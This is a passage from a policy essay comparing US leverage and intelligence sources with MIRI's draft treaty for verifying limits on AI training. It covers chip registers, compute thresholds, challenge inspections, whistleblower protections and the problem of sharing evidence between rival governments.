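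Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights, so one copy could run on two ordinary servers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a cluster of 100 chips doesn't look unusual from outside. Even if South Korea sincerely promised to delete every copy, American officials would have no good way to confirm that it had.

Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring every running copy of a model to be difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all of them. They see more promise in closely monitoring a data center and securing it well enough that the weights can't leave. The two governments would have to set this up before the training ended, and the United States would first have to know about the project.

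American pressure could still affect what the ministry did next. Running thousands of copies of the model at once or training a successor takes far more than two servers. Washington could withhold new chips until Seoul opened the cluster to inspectors. The ministry could still use the first model, but without a successor it would gradually become outdated.

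## A draft AI treaty compared with leverage and inside sources

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft AI treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it because they fear that AI much smarter than people would wipe out humanity. They want governments to halt development until it is safe, which could take decades, but concede that the political will for this does not exist. Their draft is still useful for comparison because it specifies who would count the chips, who could enter a data center and what would happen to a country that cheated.

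The United States and China would run the agreement, and nearly every other country would have to join. The drafters expect that if only those two stopped, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years. The agreement would therefore also have to cover South Korea, Japan and France.

### The limit on training

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. The secret South Korean project in the worked example used 3.5 × 10^26, 350 times the limit, and its 100,000 chips would have passed 10^24 in about seven hours. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval for the run from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

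The limit on training compute is far below what leading developers use today. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep running those models but not train them much further. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient, to keep the limit from becoming obsolete, but that ban would be much harder to check than the limit.

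### The chip register

The draft treaty would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would give an international technical body a register of these chips, including their location and serial numbers where available. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

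The technical body would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Most of them come from Taiwan, which China would not accept as an ordinary member. The drafters suggest copying the three-way agreement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

In one version of the worked example, the ministry trained its hacking model inside a data center that everyone knew about. Under the agreement, that site would have inspectors, cameras, and meters for power and network traffic, giving the inspectors the access they need to check the operator's record of jobs. If they could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

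The draft treaty makes one large concession by letting countries negotiate less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. This might persuade more governments to sign, but a secret military project would probably be at such a site.

### Intelligence, whistleblowers and suspected sites

Article X of the draft deals with undeclared violations. Countries would keep using their own satellites and intercepts, and would promise not to obstruct each other's. They could not punish anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. South Korea would need to exempt such reports from its new espionage law.

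A country could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so Washington could block one in Japan and Beijing could block one in China. *Article X*, a version of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority of the governing council, but in a council of two that would still mean both members.

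If the council found a violation, it could order the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could also act alone, and as a last resort bomb a data center. The other members would agree not to treat a necessary and proportionate strike as aggression. This promise is risky for American allies because China could cite it after attacking a data center in South Korea, which the United States has a treaty obligation to defend. The council would review the strike afterward but could not condemn it without China's consent.

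### What inspectors, interviews and intelligence can establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six ways to check large AI projects. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network that connects them, and sensors that measure things like their power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The researchers think any of the six could eventually detect large violations by itself, but that a determined government could probably get around the current technical methods.

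Once the technical methods work, they would provide the most detailed information. Features inside the chip could record what it had computed, and an outside check could show whether a declared job accounted for the electricity the chips used. But the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware close to the chips, and accurate measurement might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring inside chips. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the site or keep the chips switched off.

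Methods that rely on people could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower program in which a company regularly sends employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit lasts the same length of time, so the company cannot tell who reported something. Employees can also tell the inspectors whether the company's declarations about their own work are true. These visits would be much safer than meeting a CIA officer near a night market, as Chang Hsien-yi did in Taipei, but they require the company's cooperation.

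Interviews may expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but they work badly if the staff are few, loyal and well rehearsed. Intelligence gathering is the only one of the six methods designed to work without the suspect's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues point out that its findings are "harder for third parties to verify".

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by one of the treaty's drafters, lists 28 possible measures governments could use to enforce the ban on research. Scher writes that whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to introduce, while checking how chips are used still needs substantial research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best ways of finding covert projects, and automated code review to be among the best ways of checking organizations that have declared themselves.

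Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. He cites a study that found developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models using computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Inspectors could not reliably find every cluster that small. Human researchers can still reveal secret work, but AI systems are taking over more of their research, and a copy of an AI system is much harder to find than a person.

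### How the two approaches compare

The table compares what a patron can do now with what the draft agreement would provide if countries adopted it and its monitoring worked.

| Job | Leverage and inside sources | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Large chip purchases are visible. Learning their purpose usually takes an informant. | Inspectors would see how declared chips were used. Finding hidden ones would still take informants and intelligence. |
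| Prove | The ally can deny an informant's account or call his files forgeries. | Inspectors would need to show only that a run exceeded a number. |
| Stop | The patron can withhold chips, and the ally may retaliate. | Inspectors could refuse or pause a declared run. Sanctions or force would follow if a country defied them. |
| Reassure others | Other countries have to trust the patron. | The United States and China would receive the same inspection data. |

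The agreement would help most with proving a violation, because nobody would have to show what a model was for. Inspectors would still have to know which building to visit, so the agreement would help least with detecting a hidden cluster.

### The missing rule

In the 1970s, the United States based its demands on promises that South Korea and Taiwan had already made by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, and they built the bomb. Four cases are too few to show that the treaty made the difference, but it gave Washington a reason for its demands, and other governments accepted that reason.

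No such rule covers AI. If Washington told Seoul to stop training a model, Seoul could fairly ask which promise it had broken. It could also ask why American companies could train larger ones. Acting Foreign Minister Lho asked a similar question in 1975, when he wanted to know why Japan could have a reprocessing plant.

However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed reprocessing under safeguards, and the United States still made South Korea cancel its reprocessing plant. Leverage can therefore stop an ally from doing something the rules allow, at least when that ally needs a loan and a reactor.

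Washington could also create the missing rule one ally at a time. For example, it could sell chips to South Korea on condition that its government declare any training run above 10^26 operations. Negotiating that would take months instead of years, and a hidden run would then break a promise, as Taiwan's secret plutonium plant did in 1988.

The objection about fairness would remain if American companies did not have to declare their own runs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal too, but it offered the countries that gave up nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Access to chips might serve the same purpose for AI, provided the United States did not cut it off for unrelated reasons.

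### Evidence that Beijing could believe

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, China would want to know that Japan and South Korea were not continuing the work on America's behalf. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the two rivals to catch each other, because each would gain by exposing the other's cheating. That reasoning fails when the cheater is an American ally, because the United States might prefer to handle the matter quietly or to benefit from the project. It spent years, for example, helping to keep Israel's nuclear program secret.

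Secret sources make the difficulty worse. An American official could not reveal a Korean informant's identity to Chinese diplomats, and the diplomats could not rule out that a document without a source was fabricated. In 1976 Beijing did not believe that Washington was really trying to stop Taiwan's nuclear program.

China would not depend entirely on American honesty, because it has its own satellites, hackers and agents. It could probably find a large new data center in South Korea, but would have much more trouble finding out what a known data center was computing. The draft agreement would let Chinese inspectors check this themselves, and would require the technical body to pass everything it learned to both governments.

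Those inspectors would also learn things that South Korea would rather keep from China. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Someone checking a training run could find out how quickly a country can mobilize its computers and where its bottlenecks are. Korean chipmakers, already worried about technology leaking to China, would have good reason to object.

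Daley uses the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests to illustrate the political problem. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

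He expects a vicious circle with AI. A government that fears spying will limit access, its rival will become less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement will demand still more access. He proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, with a record that lets the inspected country check what information left the building. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few narrow tests, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

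Inspectors from neutral countries might be easier to accept. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that would hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. South Korea would probably prefer a Swiss or Brazilian inspector to a Chinese one. China might also accept neutral inspectors if it helped choose them and saw their results.

### Who would watch American developers

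Leverage works on countries that need something from the United States, but it does not help monitor OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory chips, but it has no obvious way of learning what happens inside an American laboratory. If the greatest danger comes from the most advanced models, a system that monitors only allies would miss it.

The US government can monitor its own companies, which may make their models safer, but this does not help the Japanese or Chinese government if it worries about what the US government will do with those models.

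Under the draft agreement, Chinese inspectors would work in American data centers, and both governments could place auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. This would be a real check on the United States, but allies would not control it. South Korea would have no seat on the governing council at first. It could ask for an inspection in California, but the United States could refuse. South Korean developers would also need American and Chinese approval for fairly small training runs, so the treaty would reduce South Korea's independence more than American pressure does now.

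Whether Washington would agree to any of this depends on what it expects from the race. Daley argues that mutual monitoring makes sense if neither side can be confident that a lead will last. A government that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to let a rival see how far ahead it was.

### The case for starting without a treaty

Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests, and many of those ideas went into the 1996 treaty, which has still not come into force. An AI agreement might move faster, especially after a disaster, but it would have to settle most of the disputes described above. Even after it was signed, secure monitoring equipment might be years away.

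The United States can examine chip sales and watch for informants today without a treaty, and much of what it learned would be useful later. Scher and colleagues themselves want governments to start tracking chips before any agreement, so that they know roughly what other countries own when the first registers arrive. Waiting for a treaty would give anyone planning to cheat more time to hide chips.

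The history of nuclear inspection also supports starting with an imperfect system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. He knows of no major failure by the strongest systems, although only a few countries have seriously tested them. He recommends building a limited system for AI that governments can expand when they become more worried.

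Pressure may still make a later treaty harder to reach, because an ally that has lost access to chips because of an informant's tip may become more secretive. American pressure on Taiwan led to regular inspections instead, but Taiwan had far less leverage over the United States then than South Korea has now.

A more modest agreement than MIRI's might be possible sooner. Daley analyzes one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, without limiting what anyone could build. Allies could adopt the same rule among themselves. It would give other governments warning and make hiding a training run a violation, though it would not stop a dangerous model.

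### Letting intelligence guide the inspectors

Nuclear inspectors already combine the two approaches. The IAEA has no spies, so national intelligence agencies voluntarily tell it where to look for undeclared sites. Intelligence helped the IAEA investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors, and the refusal was informative but did not stop its program.

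For AI, a Korean administrator might tell the CIA that a ministry is training a secret model in a commercial data center. Washington could then give the technical body the address and the dates, but not the administrator's name. Inspectors would compare the operator's declarations with the power records for those weeks and rerun some of the jobs. If they found a large undeclared run, their measurements would become the evidence, so Seoul could not dismiss it as an American invention and Beijing would not have to trust the CIA.

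This division of labor seems better than either method alone, because informants are good at finding violations and inspectors at proving them. But it depends on the United States being willing to report an ally, and a president who wanted South Korea's help against China might keep the tip secret.

A protected channel to the technical body would let the administrator report without going through the American government. The draft provides one, but its rules conflict. The body must keep a whistleblower's name secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives. A frightened employee would want this conflict resolved before reporting anything. Even if his name were withheld, a tip that only five people could have given would put all five under suspicion.

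The 24 hours before a challenge inspection would also matter more for AI than for plutonium, because an engineer could delete the logs and move the model in that time. Searching people at the gate would help only if no one had already sent the model out over the network. Continuous monitoring of declared sites would preserve much of the evidence, so a challenge inspection would work best where inspectors had already installed their own meters.

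Governments might hesitate to call for such visits. Scher notes that no country has ever used the challenge inspections allowed under the treaty banning chemical weapons. The threat of inspection may deter cheating, or governments may not want to accuse one another in public. The draft requires both Washington and Beijing to consent, which would make hesitation more likely.

Some tips will be wrong, and some will be excuses for spying. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear evidence in steps, first asking for an explanation and then looking more closely at the site. Inspectors would ask the country to switch the chips off during the investigation only in an extreme case. This procedure would help an innocent ally. If an informant falsely accused it today, it would have no agreed way to clear its name, and the United States might withhold chips from it.
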